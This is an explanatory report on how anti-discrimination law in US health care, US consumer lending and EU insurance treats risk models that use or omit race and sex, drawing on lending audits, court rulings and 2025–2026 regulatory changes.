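Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applied the ban to clinical tools (section 92.210 of its regulations). The rule covers hospitals and other providers with HHS funding, HHS's own programs and the federal insurance marketplace, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. A "patient care decision support tool" can be software or a paper flowchart for sorting emergency patients, but it must bear on clinical decisions, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

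Since May 1, 2025, these organizations have had two continuing duties besides the general ban. They must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure race, sex or another listed trait, and to reduce the risk that using each of those tools leads to discrimination. The rule does not forbid such inputs. A hospital could keep a cancer model that includes race if it had a good clinical reason and checked the results for each group. The duties also cover the 2021 kidney equation, because it uses age and sex. They do not cover a tool without any listed input, even if it performs badly for Black patients because it leaves out race.

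The rule remains law in late 2026. A federal court struck down its provisions on gender identity in October 2025, and HHS announced on June 2, 2026, that it would not enforce them. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers for older people, says the other prohibitions remain in force. According to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*, HHS had removed several compliance guides from its website and reorganized, which left its enforcement intentions unclear.

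A 2026 final rule also ended HHS's use of disparate impact under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers federally funded programs, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so HHS will probably be less willing to act against a race-blind tool that unintentionally serves Black patients badly. The rule doesn't protect tools that use race openly, because patients can challenge them as disparate treatment.

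Patients are already suing over the kidney multiplier. In February 2026, a judge let a Black veteran pursue a Title VI suit against UNOS over kidney scores that he says delayed his transplant (Caulder, *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*, 2026). The same month, another federal judge was considering whether to let a case against UNOS and the Los Angeles hospital Cedars-Sinai proceed on behalf of thousands of Black patients (Daily Journal, *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit*, 2026). A hospital's lawyers may conclude from these cases that the safest model is one without race, even for diseases where including race would help Black patients.

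## Consumer lending: risk models that may not see race or sex

Under the federal health rule, a hospital may keep race in a clinical model if it has a good reason and checks the results. But since the 1970s, federal law has barred American lenders from using an applicant's race or sex to decide who gets a loan and at what price. Two studies suggest that leaving out this information makes models overestimate the risk of lending to women. One of the two also found that it makes them underestimate the risk of lending to Black borrowers, so some of those borrowers would lose their loans if models used race.

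### What the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, color, religion, national origin, age, and income from public assistance. The Act covers every aspect of a credit transaction, including the interest rate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B. The latest revision of the regulation, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), notes that Congress heard in 1974 about a lender that assigned points for race and national origin.

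Regulation B now bars all these traits from credit scoring systems except age, which a statistically sound system may use as long as it does not count old age against an applicant. Lenders may also favor older applicants openly, which is why a reverse mortgage can require borrowers to be at least 62.

Outside mortgages, lenders may generally ask about race or sex only for a "self-test" of their own compliance. A 2010 law also required lenders to collect data on small-business applicants, but the Bureau narrowed that requirement in 2026, according to KPMG (2026).

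### Estimating race from a surname and an address

An auditor who wants to compare borrowers by race usually has to guess it. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two sets of census figures. One gives the racial mix of people with a certain surname, and the other gives the share of each racial group that lives in a certain area. For a borrower with surname s in area a, the probability of belonging to race r is

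P(r | s, a) = P(r | s) × P(a | r) / Σ P(k | s) × P(a | k),

where the sum runs over all racial groups k. Suppose half of the people with a surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the borrower's area. The borrower's probability of being Black is then 0.5 × 3 / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1), or 75%.

The formula assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. It is also inaccurate for people whose surname comes from outside their racial group, such as a woman who took the name of a husband of another race.

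Such errors usually make gaps look smaller. Suppose a lender earns 7% on loans to Black borrowers and 9% on loans to white borrowers. If a quarter of the people an auditor counts as Black are white, and a tenth of those counted as white are Black, the auditor will measure returns of 7.5% and 8.8%, a gap of 1.3 points instead of 2.

The errors can also exaggerate a gap, because BISG gives Black people in mostly white areas a low probability of being Black. If those people are better off than other Black borrowers, the group the auditor counts as Black will look poorer than Black borrowers really are.

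### An audit of 79,251 loans

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Madison Coots, Robert Bartlett, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel audited an online platform whose software approves and prices unsecured personal loans without human involvement. They had data on 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, including each borrower's monthly repayments and all the inputs to the lender's risk model. They estimated borrowers' race with BISG and their sex from first names.

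They looked for unfair prices, meaning price differences between groups that credit risk does not explain. The obvious methods do not work well. Comparing approval rates ignores real differences in risk. If a model does not use race, a regression that controls for the lender's inputs will find no effect of race, even if the model's errors fall on one group.

Default rates can also mislead when a lender holds every group to the same standard. Suppose a lender knows everyone's risk exactly and approves anyone with less than a 10% chance of default. In group A, half of the approved borrowers have a 2% risk and half have an 8% risk, so 5% default. In group B, a quarter have a 2% risk and the rest 8%, so 6.5% default. Someone who saw only the default rates might conclude that the lender was more lenient with group B. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. A group's average default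 rate includes borrowers well below the cutoff, so it reveals little about where the lender set it.

The auditors compared profits instead, an idea from the economist Gary Becker. A lender that prices risk correctly charges riskier borrowers more, so it should earn about the same on every group. Suppose it wants to earn 8% on a one-year loan and loses everything in a default. It must charge a borrower with an 8% risk of default 17.4% interest, because 0.92 × 1.174 = 1.08. At that rate, it earns only 5.7% if the true risk is 10%, and 10.3% if the true risk is 6%, in which case the borrower has paid too much.

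For real loans, the auditors calculated the internal rate of return, which is the annual rate r at which the repayments are worth exactly the amount lent:

loan = Σ repayment in month t / (1 + r)^(t/12).

They combined the repayments for each group, weighting each loan by the borrower's probability of belonging to that group. The lender earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. Relative to their risk, Black borrowers had received cheaper loans than the other three groups, and men had received cheaper loans than women.

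Neither lower risk nor comparison shopping explained the lender's lower profits on loans to Black borrowers and men. The lender aims for higher returns on riskier loans, and these groups had some of the highest losses and some of the highest profit targets. To test whether they were shopping around more and accepting only good offers, the auditors estimated what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant in a later set of applications had taken the first offer. The same gaps remained.

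They traced the gaps to the risk model. The lender would not share its scores, so they trained their own blind model on the same inputs. That model was well calibrated for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men, but it underestimated Black borrowers' risk and slightly overestimated women's. The lender's prices were consistent with this, since at any interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers and women less often than men.

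The audit covers only prices, so a lender that turned away Black applicants at random but gave the rest fair terms would pass. The audit also covers only one company, though the auditors cite other studies in which consumer credit scores understated Black borrowers' risk and subprime scores overstated women's.

### Who gains if the model can see race and sex

The auditors then trained an aware model, which corrected the blind model's errors but ranked borrowers hardly any better, with the AUC rising from 0.665 to 0.667. The result was similar in the colorectal cancer data.

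| Borrowers | Lender's annual return on past loans | Change in approval rate with the aware model | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% | +1 point | Little change |
| Men | 8.3% | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | 9.1% | +1.5 points | Little change |

About 15 more of every 1,000 women who apply would get a loan, but about 30 fewer of every 1,000 Black applicants would. The extra 0.8 percentage points of interest would cost a Black borrower about $140 in total on a three-year loan of $10,000 at 15%.

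The audit supports using sex in the model to help women, as did the federal probation scores, which overstated women's risk of arrest. It weakens the case for using race to help Black borrowers, because the model already underestimates their risk and correcting that error would remove the benefit. A minority group gains from a model that uses group membership only if its members are better risks than their other data suggest. American lending data indicate the opposite for Black borrowers, as the data in the job studies did.

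Refusing a loan spares some borrowers a default, but lenders set their cutoff well below the risk at which most applicants would default. If a lender refuses everyone whose risk of default is above 20%, nearly four in five of the applicants just over the cutoff would have repaid.

The label is less open to dispute in lending than in criminal justice, because a missed payment does not depend on where the police patrol. But it still reflects a borrower's circumstances. The auditors suggest that, even at the same income, some borrowers can turn to relatives in a bad month and others can't. One person who wrote to the CFPB put the median wealth of white families at about $300,000 and that of Black families at $45,000. If family wealth explains the racial gap in missed payments, a model that uses race would be accurate, but it would also charge Black borrowers for the effects of past discrimination.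 Hellman raised the same objection to parole boards that count childhood abuse against prisoners.

Another weakness of the result is that the aware model used BISG probabilities rather than borrowers' actual race. Because those probabilities depend on where the borrower lives, some of what the model learned about race may have been about neighborhoods.

The auditors wanted to expose a conflict in the law, which they think forbids both kinds of model. A model that ignores sex and overcharges women relative to their risk could count as disparate impact, while a model that uses sex to correct the overcharging is disparate treatment. They do not recommend breaking the law, and they concede that nobody knows which lawful inputs might close the gap instead.

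### Sex in a fintech lender's model under three legal regimes

Other countries settle this conflict differently, so the same applicant may get a loan in one country and be refused in another. *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) simulated the effect using public data on more than 300,000 borrowers, including their sex, from Home Credit, an international consumer lender. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* describes the three regimes the study compared.

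| Regime | May a lender collect sex? | May the model use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| European Union and Canada | Yes | Not as an input to individual decisions |
| United States, outside mortgages | No | No |

The middle row is a simplification. Canada relies on case law and human rights declarations, according to Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*. Lenders there seldom have much data on sex, the lead researcher says in Ivey Business School's *An Interview with Stephanie Kelley*.

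The researchers found that women were better credit risks than men with otherwise similar records, but had less work experience on average. In their illustration, a woman with three years of experience is as safe a borrower as a man with five, and both deserve a loan, but a man with three years does not. Because men make up about 80% of past borrowers worldwide, a model that cannot see sex rejects everyone with three years of experience, including the women who would have repaid.

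Removing sex from the models multiplied discrimination by almost 2.8 and lowered profits by about 0.25%. With sex included, women's rejection rate fell by 30% to 50% and men's stayed the same. A lender can approve more women without turning away men because the number of loans is not fixed, as the number of college places is. In the American audit, however, men lost slightly because the blind model had underpriced some of their loans.

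The fall in rejections is easier to interpret than the factor of 2.8, which is based on the gap between the share of approved women who were good borrowers and the share of approved men who were. That gap is subject to the inframarginality problem, because if women are safer borrowers on average, approved women will repay more often than approved men even when a lender holds both sexes to the same threshold. A factor can also look large when the starting gap is small.

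Kelley and colleagues also found that machine-learning models discriminated less than traditional statistical ones. The statistical models erred because they lacked a relevant input, sex. In the machine-learning models, leaving out sex also changed which other inputs the training procedure created and kept, so the models lost information useful for assessing women.

They tested three ways to use sex only in training. A lender can add copies of women's records, remove some of the men's, or use sex to choose the model's settings, such as the number of variables, before fitting it without sex. All three reduced discrimination but had drawbacks. Like reweighting the trainee records, the first two lead the lender to approve men with three years of experience, who default more often.

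A fourth method worked best. A lender that operates in several countries can train a model to predict sex where collecting it is legal and use the model's predictions where it is not. The predictions were up to 91% accurate, although predicting "man" every time would be 80% accurate in a pool that is 80% male. Using them cut discrimination by almost 70% and raised profits by 0.15%.

American lenders should not copy this, because the revised Regulation B treats an input as discriminatory if it acts as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender chose it in order to help or harm a group. A model's guess at an applicant's sex fits that description closely, and a woman whom the model mistook for a man could cite the guess in court.

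Two of the four researchers worked for a Philippine bank and its technology affiliate, and the idea for the study came from finance executives who complained about the laws. Both facts are reasons to want a replication, though the American audit, which used different data and methods, found errors in the same direction for women. The study did not examine race, so it cannot support a general claim that blind models hurt minorities.

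### Special purpose credit programs

Congress left one legal way to favor a disadvantaged group openly. The 1976 version of ECOA exempted special purpose credit programs, which lend to people the ordinary market serves badly. Governments could authorize such programs for economically disadvantaged people, nonprofits could run them for their members or for the disadvantaged, and for-profit lenders could run them "to meet special social needs" under standards set by regulators. Columbus, Ohio, already had a loan program for minority businesses, and activists had already founded feminist credit unions.

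Before July 2026, a bank needed a written plan saying whom the program would help and how. The bank also had to show that, under its usual standards, these people would probably be refused credit or get worse terms. The program could then require all participants to share a characteristic such as race or sex, and the bank could ask applicants about it.

Suppose a bank normally requires a 10% down payment on a house and finds from its data that this rule excludes many Black applicants who have steady incomes but little family wealth. Under a special purpose program, it could accept 3% from Black first-time buyers. Kleinberg and colleagues would combine this separate threshold for one group with a prediction that takes race into account. American credit law allowed a bank to take more risk on Black borrowers by lowering the threshold, but not to use race to estimate that risk more accurately.

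For decades few banks used the exemption, partly because regulators had not explained it clearly. The CFPB published advice on written plans in 2020, and federal agencies encouraged the programs in 2022.

### The federal retreat

President Trump's April 2025 order against disparate impact, Executive Order 14281, prompted much of what federal agencies have since done in employment and health care. The Justice Department has also taken Colorado to court over its AI law (covered in a later section). In lending, the CFPB proposed revisions to Regulation B in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments, and adopted the proposal unchanged. Cullen and Dykman's *CFPB Issues Final Rule Amending Regulation B* (2026) reports that the rule was published on April 22, 2026, and took effect on July 21.

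The rule made three changes. It states that ECOA does not cover disparate impact. It narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, so that a statement counts only if the lender knows or should know that it would lead a reasonable person to expect worse treatment because of a protected trait. It also bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for a special purpose program.

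In June the Bureau then withdrew its 2020 advisory opinion, which it called "now outdated" (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*). It said the old text might confuse lenders once the rule changed (Lee, 2026, *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings*). On August 25, seven federal agencies rescinded the 2022 guidance (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). Several banks, expecting the change, had already moved to close their programs (Place, 2026, *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban*).

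#### Disparate impact

The Bureau bases its argument on ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws in which it found language about the effects of a practice. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a trait and contains no such language. The old regulation relied on committee reports from 1975 and 1976, but the Bureau does not think a committee report can create liability that Congress left out of the statute.

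Defenders of the old rule answer that those reports are unusually clear. The Senate report cited *Griggs* and said that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. Regulators had read the Act that way for nearly 50 years, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the point.

Before this change, women could use the audit only to support a disparate-impact claim against a lender whose sex-blind model overcharged them. Under the Bureau's new reading of ECOA, that lender breaks no rule, and it still may not use the model that would fix the error.

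#### Special purpose programs

The Bureau argues that a program reserved for one group discriminates against everyone else, so ECOA should allow it only where people could not otherwise get credit because of the trait that defines the group. It relies on a 1976 conference report, which describes the exemption as meant for consumers who would "effectively be denied credit" without it. The Bureau found no evidence that, after 50 years of laws against credit discrimination, race or sex alone still shuts people out of any market. It also cited the 2023 admissions ruling and *Ames*, but did not call the exemption unconstitutional.

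Consumer groups replied that Congress wrote the exemption and only Congress can repeal it. They added that the Constitution restricts governments, not private banks. One commenter traced today's wealth gap to federal policy, saying that only 2% of $120 billion in federally subsidized housing between 1934 and 1962 went to nonwhite Americans. An industry commenter pointed out that the Bureau was inconsistent in dismissing the committee reports on disparate impact while relying on one to limit special purpose programs.

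The new conditions also apply to the traits that for-profit programs may still use, which are religion, marital status, age and public assistance income. The lender must have evidence that each participant would be refused credit because of that trait. Critics say this would force a lender to admit that it would otherwise break the law, since refusing credit because of someone's religion is illegal. The Bureau replied that a lender seeking an exception to the Act's central ban should have to explain why it needs one, but this does not remove the difficulty. The only example in the official commentary is an energy-saving program for elderly people, whom lenders could already favor without the exemption.

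#### The lawsuits

Opponents have sued twice. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) describes a case in the federal court for the District of Columbia that seeks to vacate the rule. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed another in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes their complaint, which challenges all three changes. The plaintiffs point out that lenders still refuse mortgages to applicants of color more often than to white applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and loan sizes. The audit is a reason for caution here. A credit score can mean something different in each group, so a gap among people with equal scores does not prove that a lender was unfair.

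Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether judges will accept the Bureau's reading. Since 2024 the Supreme Court has told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to agencies, so the disparate-impact change is the easier one to attack or defend on the text alone. The Bureau has a stronger legal position on special purpose programs, because Congress expressly told regulators to set the standards for them. The plaintiffs' best argument on those programs is that the power to set standards for a program does not include the power to abolish it.

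### What a lender may do now

| What the lender wants to do | Position under ECOA in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Give its risk model race or sex | Illegal, as before |
| Give the model a guess at race or sex in order to favor a group | Very probably illegal |
| Use age | Legal in a sound scoring system that does not penalize old age |
| Check its own model by race or sex | Legal as a self-test |
| Reserve a program for one race or sex | Illegal for for-profit lenders since July 21, 2026 |
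| Offer better terms by income or area | Legal if open to all races and both sexes, and not a pretext |
| Advertise to one group | Not treated as discouraging other groups |

A lender that finds an error in its model has few ways to correct it. It may look for new inputs that predict default and also serve women better, such as rent payments or bank records. The revised commentary suggests new products for people who fail a bank's usual standards because they have little credit history. This approach resembles Reich's proposal to gather more information instead of using group membership.

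Choosing among blind models now carries more legal risk. If two models predicted equally well and one approved more women, a lender could once justify choosing that one as a way to avoid a disparate-impact claim. The Bureau no longer recognizes such claims, and it forbids lenders to use neutral criteria designed as proxies to favor a group. A lender that documents better calibration as its reason for choosing a model has a stronger defense than one that set out to raise a group's approval rate.

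Programs based on income or place are the safest substitute for special purpose programs. A bank could offer the 3% down payment to everyone who buys in a low-income area. The offer would reach some of the same families, along with white buyers who need no help, but it would miss Black families who live elsewhere. Fryer and colleagues found a similar loss of precision when colleges stopped considering race directly.

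Lenders are also subject to laws other than ECOA. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, under a 2015 Supreme Court decision, and states can enforce their own credit laws. ECOA protects a lender that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, but this protection does not cover claims under other laws. A mortgage lender with a blind model therefore still has a reason to test it for gaps between groups, while a company that makes only personal loans now has much less reason to do so.

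## Insurance and bias correction in European law

American lenders generally may not ask borrowers about race or sex. Insurers in the European Union may ask about sex, but since December 2012 they may not charge men and women different prices because of it. The ban followed a lawsuit by a consumer group. It made car insurance more expensive for young women, who had paid less than young men because their accidents cost less. The case also affects what companies outside insurance may do when a model predicts badly for a protected group.

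### The Test-Achats ruling

In 2004 the EU adopted a directive (a law that member states must write into their own statutes) on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services. It required states to end sex-based price differences in insurance contracts signed after December 21, 2007. Under an exemption in Article 5(2), states could allow proportionate differences where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Every member state allowed sex-based prices for life insurance, and Belgium allowed them only for that type of insurance. The consumer group Test-Achats and two individuals asked the Belgian Constitutional Court to annul the Belgian law, and that court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the exemption was valid.

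The Council, which represents the member states' governments, defended the exemption. Equal treatment requires treating comparable situations alike and different situations differently, and the Council doubted that men and women were in comparable situations when their risks differed. In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court rejected this defense in four steps.

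1. Whether two situations are comparable depends on the purpose of the law in question.
2. The purpose of this directive was to give men and women the same premiums and benefits. Its preamble called different prices "exemptions" from that rule.
3. For insurance, men and women were therefore in comparable situations.
4. Lawmakers could phase in equal prices, but this exemption had no end date, so unequal prices could continue indefinitely. That contradicted the purpose of the directive and the ban on sex discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

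The exemption became invalid on December 21, 2012.

The Court treated men and women as comparable because lawmakers had written the directive on that assumption. It did not dispute the insurers' statistics or decide whether an accurate statistic can ever justify different prices. A differently worded directive might therefore have survived. The European Commission took this view in its *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), where it said that a law could treat risk-based differences as non-discriminatory, as a proposed directive did for age and disability. The Commission also concluded that the ruling did not affect a separate rule that allows different benefits for men and women in workplace pensions.

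Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who gave the judges a non-binding opinion before they ruled, went much further. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others* (2010), she argued that insurers use sex as a "substitute criterion" for things that are harder to record. Life expectancy depends on work, diet, smoking and exercise, and accidents depend on how people drive. She compared sex with race, arguing that nobody would accept a health insurer that based premiums on skin color because of skin cancer risk. In her view, a company may treat men and women differently only if it is certain that a relevant difference exists, and a correlation does not provide that certainty. The US Supreme Court showed a similar distrust of averages in the beer case, *Craig v. Boren*.

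The law professor Margarida Lima Rego describes the ruling as a break with the traditional view that insurers could use almost any criterion that actuarial science supported (*Statistics as a basis for discrimination in the insurance business*, 2014).

### Who paid more after the ban

The National Law Review put the average claim by an 18-year-old driver in the United Kingdom, then an EU member, at £4,400 for men and £2,700 for women. Suppose one in five drivers of each sex makes a claim each year and an insurer covers equal numbers of men and women. The average annual claims cost is then £540 per woman and £880 per man. Before expenses, a single price of £710 raises the woman's premium by 31% and lowers the man's by 19%.

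Actual prices moved in the same directions. The price-comparison site Uswitch (2013) compared quotes for more than 20,000 drivers before and after the ban. Average quotes rose by 8% for women and fell by 6% for men, and the gap between them shrank from 14% to 2%. For women aged 17 and 18, quotes rose by 50%. *Young women drivers impacted by EU gender directive* (Insurance Age, 2013) reports a smaller rise for young women in another index. Between September and December 2012, quotes rose by 16.4% for women aged 17 to 20 and fell by 10.7% for men of the same age.

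The two sources agree on who gained and who lost, but not on how much. Both measured quotes rather than what drivers paid, and neither had a comparison group of drivers unaffected by the ban. The second index also stopped in the month the ban began, so it would have missed any later increase.

The gap had reopened by 2017, when another comparison site found that men were paying about £170, or 27%, more than women, according to *EU Gender Directive* (2017). This figure compares the average man with the average woman, who may have different cars, mileage and driving records, so it does not show that insurers charged different prices to a man and a woman with the same details.

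Women did not lose on every product. Kokott listed the statistical differences that insurers relied on, and these indicate who should gain when everyone pays the same price.

| Product | Average difference between the sexes | Who gains from a single price |
|---|---|---|
| Car insurance | Men cause more serious accidents | Men |
| Life insurance that pays out on death | Women live longer | Men |
| Annuity, a yearly income until death | Women live longer | Women |
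| Private health insurance | Women use more medical care | Women |

A woman who was 18 in 2012 immediately paid more for car insurance and may get some of the money back when she retires. Kokott wrote that higher premiums for one sex would normally be balanced by lower premiums for the other, and that cost alone could not justify discrimination.

### Direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and proxies

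Under EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably than a person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A company can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, but direct discrimination is allowed only under narrow exceptions.

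Direct and indirect discrimination in EU law resemble disparate treatment and disparate impact in US law, but direct discrimination does not depend on intent. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an employer who bases a new employee's salary on their last one. Where women earn less than men, this practice carries the gap forward and may be indirect discrimination. A 2023 EU directive therefore bars employers from asking applicants what they used to earn.

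Insurers that stopped using sex to set prices still had many inputs that correlate with it. The Commission's guidelines allow such inputs if they are "true risk factors in their own right". A car insurer may charge more for a large engine, even though men drive more powerful cars on average, but not for a driver's height or weight, which would mostly serve to identify men.

This test leaves a gap, because an input can be a true risk factor and also work as a proxy. In an invented example, an insurer covers equal numbers of men and women. Each driver costs it £400 a year, plus £100 if the car has a large engine and £200 if the driver is male. 70% of the men and 30% of the women have large engines. The insurer can refit its price formula without sex, or it can estimate the formula with sex included, so that the charge for a large engine stays at its true £100, and then charge everyone half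 of the £200.

| Driver | Cost to the insurer | Price with sex left out | Price with sex averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, small engine | £400 | £460 | £500 |
| Woman, large engine | £500 | £640 | £600 |
| Man, small engine | £600 | £460 | £500 |
| Man, large engine | £700 | £640 | £600 |

With sex left out, the surcharge for a large engine rises from £100 to £180, because men are more likely to have large engines and engine size partly stands in for sex. The average man then pays £72 more than the average woman, compared with £40 under the averaging method and £240 before the ban. A woman with a large engine does worst, paying £140 more than she costs to insure. The averaging method is the same idea as the "colorblinding" method for criminal risk scores.

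Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2015), in *How Do Unisex Rating Regulations Affect Gender Differences in Insurance Premiums?*, compared these two approaches using a car insurer's data. They found that leaving sex out, the industry's standard method, probably lets other variables act as proxies for sex among younger and older drivers. The evidence comes from one company and doesn't show that any insurer chose inputs to get around the ban. Under the Commission's test, the insurer in the example could defend charging more for a large engine but would have more trouble defending the extra £80.

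### The limits of positive action

Positive action is the European term for measures that favor a disadvantaged group to achieve equality in practice. EU law allows member states to adopt such measures but generally does not require them to. The main exception is disability, where employers must make reasonable accommodations. Some countries let private companies take such measures and others do not, so the same program may be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

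The Court of Justice has accepted training and outreach fairly readily but has been strict about preferences in hiring. Most of the cases concern women in public jobs.

- In *Kalanke* (1995), a man and a woman were equally qualified to become a section manager in the German city of Bremen. The city chose the woman because few women worked at that pay level. The Court ruled against the city because its policy gave women "absolute and unconditional priority".
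- In *Marschall* (1997), the Court accepted a similar preference for equally qualified women. The difference was a "saving clause", which let the employer choose the man if reasons specific to him tipped the balance.
- In *Badeck* (2000), it allowed a minimum percentage of women that matched their share of graduates in each discipline, provided that somebody assessed every candidate objectively.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it struck down a university policy that allowed a sufficiently qualified woman to win a post over a better-qualified man.

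An employer may use sex to break a tie between candidates, but not automatically and not to overcome a difference in merit. Lawmakers have more freedom. A 2022 directive sets a target for the share of women among the directors of listed companies, generally 40%.

Weerts and colleagues apply these cases to hiring models. Suppose a woman scores 0.90 and a man 0.92. An employer that lowers the threshold for women until their selection rate matches men's is using something close to a quota, and the Court would probably reject it. The employer might instead treat scores within 0.05 of each other as equal, prefer the woman if women are underrepresented, and have a person review each case. That could satisfy *Marschall* if a judge accepts that a gap of 0.02 is too small to matter. This approach resembles the "banding" of exam scores that the US Supreme Court discussed in *Ricci*.

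The reviewer must also have real power to change the result. EU data protection law separately restricts decisions made solely by machines. In its 2023 *Schufa* ruling, the Court counted a credit score as such a decision because banks relied on it heavily.

### When a correction is not a preference

Few corrections to a model would pass these tests, so a company that treats every correction as positive action will probably make none. Weerts and colleagues argue against treating every correction this way. Calling a correction a preference assumes that the uncorrected model was neutral, and they give three reasons why it may not have been.

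Label bias can arise when a model learns from the ratings of recruiters who underrated women. Correcting it removes an unfair advantage for men without favoring women. But the company needs evidence that the ratings are biased, such as research on the same kind of workplace. Forcing equal selection rates is a poor remedy because it doesn't identify which women the recruiters underrated. If women also had less experience for other reasons, this method could overcorrect and become positive action.

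A model may be less accurate for some groups even when its data are sound. In 2023 the developers of Breeze, a Dutch dating app, asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether their plan to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as other users would be preferential treatment. The Institute answered that it would not, and that Breeze was obliged to act because its algorithm amplified the preferences of other users. This is the clearest official support for the argument that such corrections are not preferential treatment, though the Institute's opinions are not binding and no EU court has ruled on the point.

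The last reason is that somebody has to choose what to do with a prediction. Austria's employment service gave less help to job seekers whom its model rated as having very good or very poor prospects, and called the system neutral. Sweden used similar predictions to give more help to people with the poorest prospects. Weerts and colleagues see reconsidering how such a choice affects protected groups as part of avoiding discrimination.

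They distinguish between ways of using the protected characteristic in the model itself. Duplicating a minority's records in the training data need not disadvantage anyone, although it can distort the predicted probabilities. Supplying a patient's sex to a heart disease model may be lawful, because symptoms can differ between men and women. A model may even have separate branches for each group, which Hellman calls "tracks" and argues for. But they think a court would almost certainly find it unlawful to add a fixed amount to the score of everyone in a group without a causal link between the characteristic and the outcome, even if this made the scores more accurate.

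### Does the argument survive Test-Achats?

Weerts and colleagues cite *Test-Achats* against a fixed adjustment for a protected characteristic. They attribute to the Court the view that insurers may not use sex as a proxy for life expectancy or driving behavior, but that reasoning comes from Advocate General Kokott's opinion. The Court relied on the directive's purpose and on the lack of an end date for the exemption that let insurers use sex. It did not distinguish between a fixed surcharge and a more complex use of sex, so the ruling supports their distinction less than they suggest.

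The EU ban on sex-based insurance pricing also creates a problem for using protected characteristics to help disadvantaged groups. Including sex made car insurance prices more accurate and helped young women, but it is still illegal. Giving the pricing formula separate branches for men and women would not make it legal. If the formula counted night driving only for men, a man and a woman with the same habits would still pay different premiums because of their sex, which the directive forbids.

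The Commission's guidelines give the distinction better support. They allow life and health insurers to use a customer's sex to interpret other information about the customer. For example, a family history of breast cancer raises a woman's risk much more than a man's, and the waist-to-hip ratio that indicates obesity differs between the sexes. A modeler would represent each with an interaction term between sex and the other input. An insurer may therefore charge a woman more than a man with the same family history, though it may not charge women more because of their sex alone. The Court could disagree with the Commission's reading.

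These exceptions rest on physical differences between men and women. The preamble to the 2004 directive also says that differences in health care that result from such differences are not discrimination. A heart disease model that includes sex therefore has a strong defense in Europe, even on Kokott's strict view, but a hiring or credit model that includes sex has a weaker one. Women may be safer borrowers than men with similar records, as in the Home Credit data, but the causes of this statistical pattern are unknown, and Kokott would call sex a substitute for them.

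Weerts and colleagues add that using the characteristic is not discrimination if it harms nobody. In medicine, a better prediction for women often does men no harm. In hiring, a man who loses a place because the model uses men's and women's test scores differently has a good argument that the employer treated him less favorably. Their argument is therefore strongest for changes that a company makes before any individual decision, such as replacing a biased outcome variable or collecting better data.

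### Data on ethnicity and health

A company can correct a model only if it knows that the model is wrong for some group. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes this harder for some groups than for others. Article 9 prohibits the processing of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as a person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The categories, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists in its notes, are:

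- racial or ethnic origin
- political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, and trade union membership
- genetic data, and biometric data that identify a person
- health, sex life and sexual orientation

Sex and age are not special categories of data under the GDPR, so a European bank can record its customers' sex and compare default rates for men and women under the ordinary data rules. It needs a special legal basis to do the same for ethnic groups. Model errors that affect an ethnic minority can therefore go unnoticed for longer than errors that affect women.

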